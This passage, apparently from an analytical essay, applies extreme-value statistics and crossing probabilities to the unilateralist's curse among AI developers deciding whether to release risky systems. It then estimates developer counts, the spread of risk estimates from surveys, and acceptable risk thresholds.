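Convergence to the limit is slow here too. Hall proved in 1979 that the gap between the true distribution and the Gumbel shrinks no faster than $1/\ln N$, whatever the constants. Halving $1/\ln N$ requires squaring the number of developers. Hall also showed that the gap is at most $3/\ln N$, and Gasull, Jolis and Utzet (2013), in *On the norming constants for normal maxima*, lowered this bound to $1/\ln N$ with a different choice of constants. For ten developers, even the lower bound allows a probability to be off by 43 percentage points. With the standard constants, which the corrected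 formula also uses, Ma and Tian find that convergence is slower still, by a factor that grows like $(\ln\ln N)^2$. These theorems don't establish how accurate the formula is at $N=10$, so we have to compare it with the exact values.

Hartigan (2013), in *Bounding the Maximum of Dependent Random Variables*, points out that for independent errors the quantity $-\ln(-N\ln F(M))$ has an exact Gumbel distribution for every $N$. We approximate only when we convert this quantity back to the size of an error, because the tail of the bell curve doesn't fall by the same factor with each equal increase in error size.

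*Extreme Value Theory 3*, an online tutorial, does part of that translation better. It takes $b$ from the exact percentile and measures the scale as the distance from $b$ to the height that one error in $2.72N$ exceeds. It then adds 0.577 times that distance to $b$. The tutorial checks this method against 2,000 simulated groups at each of 13 sizes between 100 and 100,000. For ten developers, which is below the simulated range, the method gives 1.57, with less than half the corrected formula's error.

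### Formula and exact value

The last column in this table is $(0.2069\ln\ln N+0.942)^4$, a formula that *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* fitted to the exact values.

| $N$ | Exact $e(N)$ | $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ | Too high by | Corrected formula | Too high by | Fitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.564 | 1.18 | 109% | 0.75 | 33% | 0.563 |
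| 3 | 0.846 | 1.48 | 75% | 0.99 | 17% | 0.855 |
| 5 | 1.163 | 1.79 | 54% | 1.28 | 10% | 1.172 |
| 10 | 1.539 | 2.15 | 39% | 1.63 | 6% | 1.543 |
| 20 | 1.867 | 2.45 | 31% | 1.94 | 4% | 1.868 |
| 50 | 2.249 | 2.80 | 24% | 2.31 | 3% | 2.246 |
| 100 | 2.508 | 3.03 | 21% | 2.56 | 2% | 2.504 |
| 1,000 | 3.241 | 3.72 | 15% | 3.27 | 1% | 3.242 |

Gwern calls the simple formula "hopelessly inaccurate in small samples", and the table supports this. The error shrinks slowly as samples grow. *Sharp fixed n bounds and asymptotic expansions for the mean* compares the formula's 5.26 with an exact 4.86 for a million draws, and 6.44 with 6.09 for a billion, where the formula is still almost 6% too high.

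An overshoot of this size can change the conclusion about a release. Take a true risk of 10%, $\sigma=1$ and the 2% action threshold, so that a developer needs an optimistic error of 1.69 before it acts. With five developers, the simple formula puts the expected largest error at 1.79, which corresponds to an estimated risk of 1.8% and a release. The exact value is 1.16, which corresponds to 3.4%, and at that estimate nobody releases. (Some groups of five will still contain an error above 1.69.)

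The overshoot hardly changes in absolute terms. It is 0.61 for two developers, 0.63 for five, 0.61 for ten and 0.55 for fifty. Subtracting 0.6 from $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ therefore gives a good approximation that is easy to do in your head. From two developers to fifty, the result is within about 0.05 of the exact value, which is closer than the corrected formula gets anywhere in that range. The subtraction has no theoretical basis, and it becomes less accurate for larger groups.

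*Sharp fixed n bounds and asymptotic expansions for the mean* recommends a different replacement, $F^{-1}(1-0.561/N)$, where 0.561 is exp(−0.577). It gives 1.59 for ten developers and 2.54 for a hundred. The reasoning is the same as for $b$, except that we now expect 0.561 errors above the line instead of one. For very large $N$, the mean of the largest error lies at this line. In small groups the mean is slightly below this line. The exact values in the table leave an expected 0.61 errors above them at $N=5$, 0.62 at $N=10$ and 0.61 at $N=100$. Blom's 1958 formula, which for large groups amounts to using 0.625 in place of 0.561, is closer to these figures. It is therefore more accurate than the asymptotically correct formula for groups of three up to a thousand, even though it doesn't use a limit theorem.

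### What another developer adds

The simple formula is more useful for growth than for level, because an overshoot that barely changes almost cancels when we subtract one group size from another. Its slope is

$$\frac{1}{N\sqrt{2\ln N}}.$$

For $N=10$ the slope is 0.047, and the eleventh developer actually adds 0.048. For $N=5$ it is 0.111, and the sixth developer adds 0.104. The slope falls a little faster than $1/N$, mostly because a new developer matters only if it is the most optimistic of all, and the eleventh has a one-in-eleven chance of that.

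Each doubling of the number of developers adds slightly less to the expected largest error. Going from five to ten adds 0.38$\sigma$, from ten to twenty 0.33$\sigma$, and from twenty to forty 0.29$\sigma$. Going from ten to a hundred adds 0.97$\sigma$, which is less than the expected largest error among the first ten. A miscount of the developers therefore has a limited effect. Someone who counts ten when there are twenty will underestimate the expected largest error by about 18%.

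A mistake about $\sigma$, by contrast, changes the result in proportion. The expected largest error is $\sigma$ times $e(N)$, so doubling $\sigma$ doubles it at any group size. Doubling it by adding developers would take about 61 instead of five, or about 570 instead of ten. (The simple formula gives the fourth power, 625 and 10,000, which is far too many because the formula overestimates the error for small groups.) For a group of ten, cutting $\sigma$ by a tenth lowers the expected largest error by 0.15$\sigma$. Getting the same reduction by removing developers at random would mean removing two or three.

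The maximum grows this slowly when the noise has normal tails. It grows faster when the tails are heavier, and like a power of $N$ when they follow a power law, as *A method for estimating the power of moments* shows.

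## The chance that at least one estimate crosses the threshold

With a true risk of 10%, $\sigma=1$ and a 2% action threshold, a developer releases if its error reaches 1.69σ. The largest of five errors averages only 1.16σ, but it varies so much from group to group that at least one developer releases in about 21% of groups of five.

### The crossing probability

Nobody acts if all $N$ errors are below the distance to threshold, $t$. For independent errors this has probability $F(t)^N$, so the chance that at least one developer acts is

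$$P = 1-F(t)^N.$$

In the example, $F(1.69)$ is 0.955 and $0.955^5$ is 0.79, which leaves the 21% chance that at least one estimate crosses the threshold. The formula doesn't require a bell curve. *Weak Convergence (IA). Sequences of Random Vectors* (2016) states the underlying rule for independent values from the same distribution, whatever its shape.

The same calculation applies to floods. The US Geological Survey's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* defines such a flood as one with a 1 in 100 chance of being equaled or exceeded in any one year. If years are independent, the chance of at least one in 30 years is $1-0.99^{30}$, or 26%, and it reaches 50% after 69 years. A developer whose threshold is 2.33σ away also has a 1% chance of crossing it, so the chance that at least one of 69 such developers acts is about 50%.

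| $N$ | $t=1$ | $t=1.5$ | $t=2$ | $t=2.5$ | $t=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 6.7% | 2.3% | 0.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 40% | 19% | 6.7% | 1.9% | 0.40% |
| 5 | 58% | 29% | 11% | 3.1% | 0.67% |
| 10 | 82% | 50% | 21% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 97% | 75% | 37% | 12% | 2.7% |
| 50 | >99.9% | 97% | 68% | 27% | 6.5% |
| 100 | >99.9% | 99.9% | 90% | 46% | 13% |
| $N$ for an even chance | 4 | 10 | 30 | 111 | 513 |

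The last row comes from setting $F(t)^N$ equal to ½ and solving for $N$:

$$N_{1/2}=\frac{\ln 2}{-\ln F(t)}.$$

Each further σ of distance multiplies this number by a larger factor than the last. It rises from 4 to 30 between $t=1$ and $t=2$, then to 513 at $t=3$ and about 21,900 at $t=4$. If the errors are normal, a step that looks dangerous enough to put the threshold 4σ away is therefore safe from this kind of mistake at any plausible number of developers.

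If the threshold equals the expected largest error, $t=e(N)$, the crossing probability is between 45% and 50% for every group size up to a thousand. Comparing $t$ with $e(N)$ is therefore a fair way to tell whether a release is more likely than not, but a poor guide to whether the chance is acceptable. For example, with ten developers and $t=2$, $e(N)$ is nearly half a σ below the threshold, and the chance of a release is still one in five.

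### A shortcut for small probabilities

The chance that a single developer's estimate crosses the threshold is $p=1-F(t)$. When $Np$ is small, it is close to the chance that at least one of the $N$ estimates crosses. For twenty developers at $t=3$, it gives $20\times0.135\%=2.7\%$, which matches the table.

$Np$ is the expected number of developers whose estimates cross the threshold. It is never below the probability that at least one crosses, even if the errors are not independent, because it counts a group with two crossing developers twice. If the errors are independent, $Np$ exceeds that probability by at most $(Np)^2/2$. So if $Np$ is 10%, that probability is at least 9.5%. $Np$ can also be above one, in which case it can't be a probability.

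A slightly longer formula, $1-\exp(-Np)$, works for larger groups too. It errs in the other direction, because $(1-p)^N$ is never more than $\exp(-Np)$, an inequality that *The random analyst* (2026) uses to show that some estimate will almost surely cross a threshold if there are enough of them. At $t=2$ the three compare as follows:

| $N$ | $Np$ | $1-\exp(-Np)$ | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.4% | 10.8% | 10.9% |
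| 10 | 22.8% | 20.3% | 20.6% |
| 20 | 45.5% | 36.6% | 36.9% |
| 100 | 228% | 89.7% | 90.0% |

The longer formula treats the number of developers whose estimates cross the threshold as a Poisson variable, the standard model for counts of rare independent events. *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) includes the result that no probability calculated from this approximation can be wrong by more than the sum of $p^2$ over the developers. For twenty developers at $t=2$, this bound is one percentage point and the actual error is 0.3 points. For five developers at $t=1$, the bound is 13 points and the actual error is 3, so the exact formula is preferable there.

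The Gumbel limit worked tolerably well for the average of the largest error, but it is less accurate for the chance of crossing a threshold. *Sharp large deviation estimates for Gaussian extrema* (2025) reports that the probability of a very large maximum falls off much faster than the Gumbel distribution predicts. With ten developers and $t=3$, the Gumbel formula with its standard constants gives 2.9%, while the exact value is 1.3%. At $t=4$, it gives eleven times the exact value. The exact formula needs only one value of $F$ and a power, so there is little reason to use anything else.

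### One developer over the line, or several

The crossing probability includes cases where only one developer crosses the threshold and cases where several do. If several cross, persuading the most optimistic one to wait may not prevent a release.

With ten developers and $t=2$, exactly one crosses the threshold in 18.5% of cases, and two or more cross in 2.1%. When any developer crosses, it is usually only one, so persuading the most optimistic developer not to release would cut the chance of a release from 21% to 2%. At $t=1$, exactly one crosses in 34% of cases and two or more in 49%. Persuading the most optimistic developer would then only reduce the chance from 82% to 49%, because another developer is often ready to go ahead.

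Developers that cross a distant threshold usually don't cross it by much. The average error among those beyond $t$ is $f(t)/(1-F(t))$, which exceeds $t$ by 0.53σ at $t=1$, 0.37σ at $t=2$ and 0.28σ at $t=3$. *The random analyst* proves that the reported estimate converges on the threshold if the noise shrinks while the number of candidate estimates grows fast enough for one of them to cross. In the opening example, where the true risk is 10% and the threshold 2%, the average error among those that cross corresponds to an estimated risk of about 1.3%. Developer 3's estimate of 1.5% was therefore fairly ordinary for a developer that crosses, and it would not have looked absurd to anyone, including Developer 3.

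### Why the chance can double while the expected error barely moves

Going from ten developers to twenty raises the expected largest error by about a fifth, from 1.54σ to 1.87σ. At $t=3$, it roughly doubles the chance that at least one estimate crosses the threshold, from 1.3% to 2.7%.

Adding a developer to a group of $N$ raises the crossing probability by

$$p\,F(t)^N,$$

which is the chance that the newcomer crosses and nobody else has. As long as crossings are rare, $F(t)^N$ is close to 1 and every developer adds nearly the same amount. At $t=3$ the first developer contributes 0.135 percentage points and the eleventh 0.133. The expected largest error, by contrast, grows by 0.564σ with the second developer and by only 0.048σ with the eleventh.

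The increase in the expected largest error equals the area between the two curves of crossing probability, which comes to 0.33σ over all thresholds. Going from ten to twenty developers raises the crossing probability by 0.1 percentage points at $t=0$, 15 at $t=1$, 25 at $t=1.5$, 16 at $t=2$ and 1.3 at $t=3$. The rise at $t=3$ adds very little to the total area, even though it doubles the chance of crossing that threshold. The expected largest error is therefore insensitive to changes in the far tail, but if the true risk is well above the threshold, a catastrophic release would come from an error in that tail.

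Doubling the number of developers should have about the same effect as moving the threshold closer by $(\ln 2)/t$, or 0.23σ at $t=3$ (the exact figure is 0.22σ). This follows from the rule behind the Gumbel limit, which *Recent progress in coalescent theory* (2009) also gives. Raising a high threshold $t$ by $x/t$ multiplies the expected number of errors above it by about $\exp(-x)$. A small shift has a large effect because the bell curve falls so steeply at a high threshold.

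This steepness makes the result far more sensitive to the noise than to the number of developers. The distance to the threshold is a gap in log-odds divided by $\sigma$, so if the true noise is 50% larger than we thought, a threshold we placed at 3σ is really at 2σ. For ten developers, the chance of a release then rises from 1.3% to 21%. With the threshold still at 3σ, it would take about 170 developers to reach 21%.

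The shape of the errors matters as well. It made almost no difference to the expected largest of five errors, but a distant threshold is another matter. Compare normal errors with uniform ones and with Laplace errors, whose distribution consists of two exponential curves back to back and has heavier tails. All three have the same $\sigma$, and there are five developers:

| Shape of the errors | Chance at $t=1$ | Chance at $t=3$ |
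|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 69% | 0 |
| Normal | 58% | 0.7% |
| Laplace | 48% | 3.5% |

Heavier tails make crossing a nearby threshold somewhat less likely and crossing a distant one much more likely. With a hundred developers at $t=3$, the crossing probability is 51% for Laplace errors, compared with 13% for normal errors. Nobody has enough data on developers' errors to distinguish these shapes three standard deviations out, so the table's figures for $t=3$ are much less reliable than those for $t=1$.

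### The published figures and the limit theorem

Bostrom and colleagues plot the crossing probability for normal errors with $\sigma=1$. Their true value $V^*$ corresponds to $-t$, so an initiative with a true value of −1 corresponds to the $t=1$ column. For five agents, they report a 50% chance that at least one agent acts when the true value is near −1. The chance is 58% at exactly −1 and 50% at −1.13.

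They also say that at −1 the probability passes 50% with four agents. It is actually 49.9% with four, so it takes five to pass 50%. This slip doesn't affect their argument.

In an endnote to the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues prove that the chance of a mistaken initiative rises towards 1 as the number of agents grows. If $F(-V^*)$ is below 1, raising it to a high enough power brings it as close to 0 as we like. The exception is when $F(-V^*)$ equals 1, which happens if errors have an upper limit and the initiative's harm exceeds that limit. No agent can then make a large enough mistake, however many there are. This is why the table above shows zero for uniform errors, which can't exceed 1.73σ.

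For any real group of AI developers, the value of $t$ matters more than the fact that the limit is 1. The theorem applies at both $t=1$ and $t=3$, but reaching a 90% chance takes 14 developers at $t=1$ and about 1,700 at $t=3$.

Another of their endnotes considers agents with a pessimism bias. As long as errors can still lead to a mistaken action, the chance of one keeps growing with $N$, although the pessimism may happen to balance the bias toward action that comes from having many agents. In our notation, a shared pessimism of 1σ adds 1 to $t$. For twenty developers at $t=1$, this would reduce the chance of a release from 97% to 37%, but with a hundred developers it would be back up to 90%.

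These figures are based on the assumption that a developer acts whenever its own estimate passes the threshold. Experiments suggest that people behave roughly, but not exactly, this way. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including scenario studies with AI researchers, policymakers and doctors, and economic games with laypeople. Participants often went ahead when their own information made the step look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. Some held back because they didn't want sole responsibility for a bad outcome, but people still usually acted alone too often. This reluctance reduced the excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. The formula may therefore overstate the danger most for small groups of developers who know that their decision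 has high stakes.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* raises a theoretical objection too. The post applies a 1998 result by Feddersen and Pesendorfer to argue that acting only on one's own impression is not an equilibrium. An agent that cares only about the outcome, and expects everyone else to follow this rule, would do better to change its own. The crossing probabilities here describe developers who follow the naive rule, and more thoughtful ones would act less often.

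### Acting and acting wrongly

A crossing is a mistake only if the true risk is above the threshold. Suppose the true risk in the example is 1% instead of 10%. The release is then worth making, and $t$ is −0.70. A lone developer would release 76% of the time. With five developers, the chance that at least one releases is 99.9%, which is the right result. Bostrom and colleagues therefore see no problem for initiatives whose true value is positive.

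Mistakes are equally common on both sides of the threshold, but their consequences differ. With five developers, the chance that at least one is on the wrong side is 58% at both $t=1$ and $t=-1$. At $t=1$, one such mistake is enough for a harmful release, whereas at $t=-1$ a good release fails to happen only if all five developers are mistaken, which has a probability of 0.01%.

The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* observes that people tend to invoke the curse when they want to stop someone else from doing something that might cause harm. Whether unilateral action does more harm than good overall depends on how many of the available actions are good, which $1-F(t)^N$ does not measure.

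Suppose the true values of steps are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that half of all steps are good, and the errors also have $\sigma=1$. Bostrom and colleagues use the same assumptions in one of their examples. For a step of value $V$, let $u=F(-V)$, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The probability that nobody acts is $u^N$. This averages $1/(N+1)$ over all steps, so somebody acts on a fraction $N/(N+1)$ of them. Harmful steps are those with $u$ above ½, and averaging $1-u^N$ over that half gives the chance that somebody acts on a harmful step.

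| $N$ | Someone acts | Someone acts wrongly | Good step missed | Average value per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0.282 |
| 2 | 67% | 21% | 4.2% | 0.282 |
| 5 | 83% | 34% | 0.3% | 0.211 |
| 10 | 91% | 41% | 0.004% | 0.144 |

The last column is $e(N+1)/(N+1)$, because averaging $V$ over the steps that somebody takes produces the same integral as the expected largest of $N+1$ errors, divided by $N+1$. Adding a second developer leaves the average unchanged, because the good steps that the first would have missed exactly offset the extra harmful ones. From the third developer onwards the average falls, but it stays above zero, the value of never acting. On these assumptions, naive unilateral action is therefore still better than a blanket refusal.

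A symmetric mix of values doesn't fit an AI release with a small chance of an enormous loss well. With a benefit of 1 and a loss of 49, the value of a release can range from −49 to +1. Missing a good release then forgoes at most 1, while making a wrong one can lose far more. Two developers miss fewer good releases than one but make more wrong ones. These effects balanced under the symmetric mix, but here two developers do worse than one.

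## How many developers count, and how far their risk estimates spread

To apply the formulas to AI, we need the number of developers, the size of the noise in their estimates and an action threshold. Nobody publishes any of these directly. Reasonable counts of developers range from five to thirty-three, depending on who is included. We have to estimate the noise from surveys that asked people other than the developers a somewhat different question, and there is very little evidence on thresholds.

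### Five developers or thirty-three

The narrowest group worth counting is the companies that could build the world's most capable AI system next. *AI Chip Users* (2026), a set of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (xAI in older sources) as the developers with the most computing power in 2025 and 2026. The estimates do not yet cover Chinese developers because Epoch began with American companies, which it knows better.

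Ranking developers by test results gives much the same group. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines a model's overall ability into a single score, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in May 2026. Models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta scored 155 to 157, and models from three Chinese developers (Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai) scored 150 to 152. The scores are too uncertain to separate the two groups cleanly. The interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 156 to 167, and the interval for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159.

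The European Union's AI Act instead uses training compute, identifying models that pose "systemic risks" by whether they took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations to train, as Epoch AI explains. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 models above this threshold, from 12 developers. The list includes Inflection and the Saudi oil company Aramco, which few people would place at the frontier, but not DeepSeek or Moonshot. Compute is an unreliable guide to which developers are close behind the frontier. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, with little more than a hundredth of the estimated training compute. More developers also exceed a fixed threshold every year as computing power grows.

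*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) has the widest count of companies. It asked a survey question of 241 models available through one commercial interface, and those models came from 33 developers. Many of these developers are nowhere near the frontier today, but each has its own model and could improve it.

### Why the count depends on the waiting time

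Suppose the five leading developers all judge a new kind of system too dangerous to release, and hold back. Some months later the next group of developers can build something equally capable, and all of them must also hold back to prevent a release. $N$ therefore grows as long as nobody releases such a system. If one of the first five does release one, later developers no longer affect the crossing probability.

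How fast $N$ grows depends on how far behind the followers are. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Kimi K2.6, a typical case, scored 152 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings, lists a lag of three months in October 2025 and one of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. So the relevant lag depends on which skill makes the system dangerous.

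These lags come from a period in which the leaders kept releasing their models. Followers can learn from a released model, for instance by distillation (training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs). If the leaders withheld their models, followers would have less to copy and would probably take longer than four months to catch up.

| Time since the first developer could release | Who can take the step | $N$ |
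|---|---|---|
| None | The five largest American developers | 5 |
| Four to seven months, perhaps longer | The same five and China's leading firms | about 11 |
| A year or more | Most companies with a model of their own | up to 33 |

The figure of 11 includes the "six leading AI firms" in China that Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* mentions. The last row is an upper bound, since some of the 33 will never catch up.

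People who modify released models form a much larger group. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with suitable hardware can alter the model and remove its safeguards. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year. Released models can already do some harm. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each.

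But these people don't belong in the $N$ for the original release, because they can act only after somebody has released the weights. They face a second decision, with its own risk and its own $N$, which could be in the thousands. The model also fits them badly, because somebody who downloads the weights may make no risk estimate at all, whereas a developer with a safety team may well make one before acting.

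$N$ could also be smaller than five. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the decision as one between two states, on the grounds that few places have the necessary computing power and talent. Governments can stop a company from acting alone, and if the US government restrained all its developers, five American developers would count as one decision-maker. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave an even chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

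### From quartiles to σ

A quarter of a bell curve lies more than 0.6745σ above the middle, and another quarter lies more than 0.6745σ below it. The two quartiles are therefore 1.349σ apart. If estimates follow a bell curve in log-odds, we can recover σ from the quartiles of a survey:

$$\sigma=\frac{\text{log-odds of upper quartile}-\text{log-odds of lower quartile}}{1.349}.$$

For example, quartiles of 4% and 22% have log-odds of −3.18 and −1.27, so σ is 1.91/1.349, or 1.42. Quartiles are more convenient here than an ordinary standard deviation because some respondents answer 0%, which has log-odds of minus infinity.

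AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, published the newest large survey in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business publication Portfolio, gives its main results. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About one in ten responded, and 1,580 responses remained after people invited by mistake were removed. The researchers answered in December 2024, so the figures were 21 months old when published.

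Of these researchers, 1,489 estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. 51% of them gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The median is therefore 10% and the upper quartile 25%. Portfolio's account has no lower quartile, so we use the upper half of the curve alone and divide by 0.6745:

$$\sigma\approx\frac{-1.10-(-2.20)}{0.6745}\approx 1.63.$$

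This result is fragile, because people answer in round numbers. Only 51% of the researchers were at 10% or above. If two in every hundred had written 5% where they wrote 10%, the median would have dropped below 10%, probably to 5%. The same calculation would then give

$$\sigma\approx\frac{-1.10-(-2.94)}{0.6745}\approx 2.74.$$

A bell curve in log-odds with a median of 10% and σ = 1.63 has a mean of 17.7%, and one with a median of 5% and σ = 2.74 has a mean of 18.3%. The mean among the surveyed researchers was 18.2%, which fits either curve, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

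The previous round of the survey, from 2023, gives a value in between. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 answers to one version of the question, which implies a σ of about 2.4. The surveys therefore put σ among researchers between 1.6 and 2.7. Moving one σ in the optimistic direction from an estimate of 10% gives 2.1% if σ is 1.63, and 0.7% if σ is 2.74.

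Language models agree far more closely than people do. The 241 models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* answered the same question with a median of 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. The middle 90% of a bell curve is 3.29σ wide, so

$$\sigma\approx\frac{-1.67-(-3.32)}{3.29}\approx 0.50.$$

Language models learn from much of the same text, so they are a useful example of estimators that share a lot of information. Their agreement isn't evidence that 10% is correct.

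### What people in the laboratories have said

Estimates from the people who decide on releases would be better, but few exist. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which calls for treating extinction risk from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contains no probability, so someone with an estimate of 1% and someone with an estimate of 50% could both sign it.

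Staff members have been more specific. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three figures for human extinction:

- Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts it above 10% within the next decade.
- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about 50%, with no date.
- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

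If we ignore the conditions on the 10%, 50% and 70% estimates, their standard deviation in log-odds is 1.6, the same as in the survey. I wouldn't draw any conclusion from the match, since there are only three estimates and each is for a different question.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks but doesn't run a laboratory, called a 10% risk within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" in September 2026, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He also said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. The same article quotes Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, as saying that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and are more afraid in private. If Coxon is right, the estimates executives give in public are lower than what they believe, and a sample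 of those estimates would reflect public relations as well as beliefs.

We can't use developers' safety reports to measure how far their risk estimates spread. A report usually rates the risk from the developer's own model in words such as "low" or "very low", which we can't convert into log-odds without knowing what the developer means by them. And when two developers rate two different models, their ratings may differ because the risks differ.

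### How much of the spread is error

In the model, σ measures how far estimates of one and the same event lie from the truth. A survey measures how far respondents lie from one another, and they may not have the same event in mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's median experts show how much this matters:

| Event | Deadline | Median estimate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% | 0.49 |
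| AI kills over 10% of people, after rapid AI progress | 2100 | 10% | −2.20 |
| The same | 2030 | 1% | −4.60 |
| AI kills over 10% of people, after slow AI progress | 2100 | 2% | −3.89 |
| The same | 2030 | 0.08% | −7.13 |

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines "catastrophe" even more broadly, to include harm that causes at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. In it, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. Because the definition is so broad, these answers aren't comparable with estimates of extinction.

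With rapid progress, moving the deadline from 2030 to 2100 raises the estimate by 2.4 log-odds units. AI Impacts' general question has no deadline at all. Two researchers who agree about everything could therefore give very different answers because one is thinking of the next few years and the other of the whole century. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that half the respondents had 2030 in mind and half 2100. This alone would produce a standard deviation of 1.2. Variances of independent parts add up, so if the total σ is 1.63, what remains for real disagreement is

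$$\sqrt{1.63^2-1.20^2}\approx 1.10.$$

If the total is 2.4, the remainder is 2.1. I assumed the even split, and a less extreme one would remove less. Question wording also adds some spread. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the 2023 survey randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions of the question, with medians of either 5% or 10%, which are 0.75 apart in log-odds.

The part of the spread that comes from different starting beliefs does belong in σ. The table implies that an expert who switches from expecting slow progress to expecting rapid progress raises the estimate for 2100 from 2% to 10%, an increase of 1.7 log-odds units. If a developer expects slow progress and turns out to be wrong, its estimate was too optimistic, and it may have acted on that estimate. But including this spread breaks the assumption that errors are independent from one decision to the next, because a developer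 with optimistic starting beliefs will tend to be the most optimistic every time.

Such differences can survive long discussion. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and AI experts who disagreed about the risk. The concerned participants, all experts in the field, gave AI a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. But the organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so we can't use the group's spread to estimate σ for anyone else.

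Selection can also move the whole distribution. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports answers to nearly the same question from the audience of an event at Harvard. The median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. That is a difference of almost three log-odds units, and people who attend an event on existential risk have selected themselves. AI Impacts' sample probably under-represents staff of the leading companies, the people whose errors we want to know. These companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its names.

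There are two reasons to expect a smaller σ among companies than among individual researchers. A company that is about to release a system has tested it, whereas a survey respondent is guessing about systems that don't exist yet. A company's view also usually combines the views of several people. If four colleagues have independent errors and average their log-odds, σ falls by half. (It falls by less if they have all read the same memo.)

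On the other hand, a survey can't detect an error that everybody makes. If all developers have read the same misleading test results, their estimates will be close together and wrong, so the spread understates how far each one is from the truth. Experts seem to expect large errors. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in a panel's forecasts of AI progress came from disagreement between experts, and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. An expert's own uncertainty was therefore typically about as large as the disagreement between experts. Most of those forecasts weren't about catastrophes, so this only weakly supports using the survey spread to estimate the size of the errors.

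I would use σ = 1 as a central value, 0.5 for developers who share much of their evidence, and 2 for a spread close to that in the raw surveys.

### How much risk is acceptable

Aaronson's 2% is one of the few action thresholds stated as a number. The leading companies' safety policies mostly specify which model capabilities require added safeguards, without setting a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe.

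Under many risk-governance frameworks in other fields, a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years is "intolerable", according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Spread evenly, this is 2.1% a year. This limit is for events much milder than extinction, so the limit for extinction should be well below it.

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of the national security experts surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. The survey had 111 respondents, according to the title of Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development. Taken literally, the typical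 respondent's risk estimate is too high to meet their own threshold, which is the situation in which one unusually optimistic developer matters.

Any threshold has to cover the same period as the estimate. With a 2% threshold and the Forecasting Research Institute's medians for rapid progress, a developer that looks only as far as 2030 sees a 1% risk and goes ahead, while one that looks to 2050 sees 5% and holds back. Häggström's warning about judging each release separately also applies. Twenty releases at 0.5% each would all fall below a 2% threshold, but together they carry a risk of nearly 10%.

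#### The threshold in a race between states

Roussel and colleagues instead fix the risk and ask how large the loss from a catastrophe must be before a state that cares only about itself prefers to pause. In their model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A state that wins while racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a state that pauses carries no such risk. A safe win is worth 1, and each state loses $C$ in a catastrophe. The 15% is their estimate of the danger, not a limit on the risk they consider acceptable. They chose it in light of surveys in which 38% to 51% of researchers gave such disasters at least a 10% chance.

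For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, their formulas imply that pausing is better once $C$ exceeds 1.6 if the rival pauses, but only once $C$ exceeds 8.9 if the rival races.

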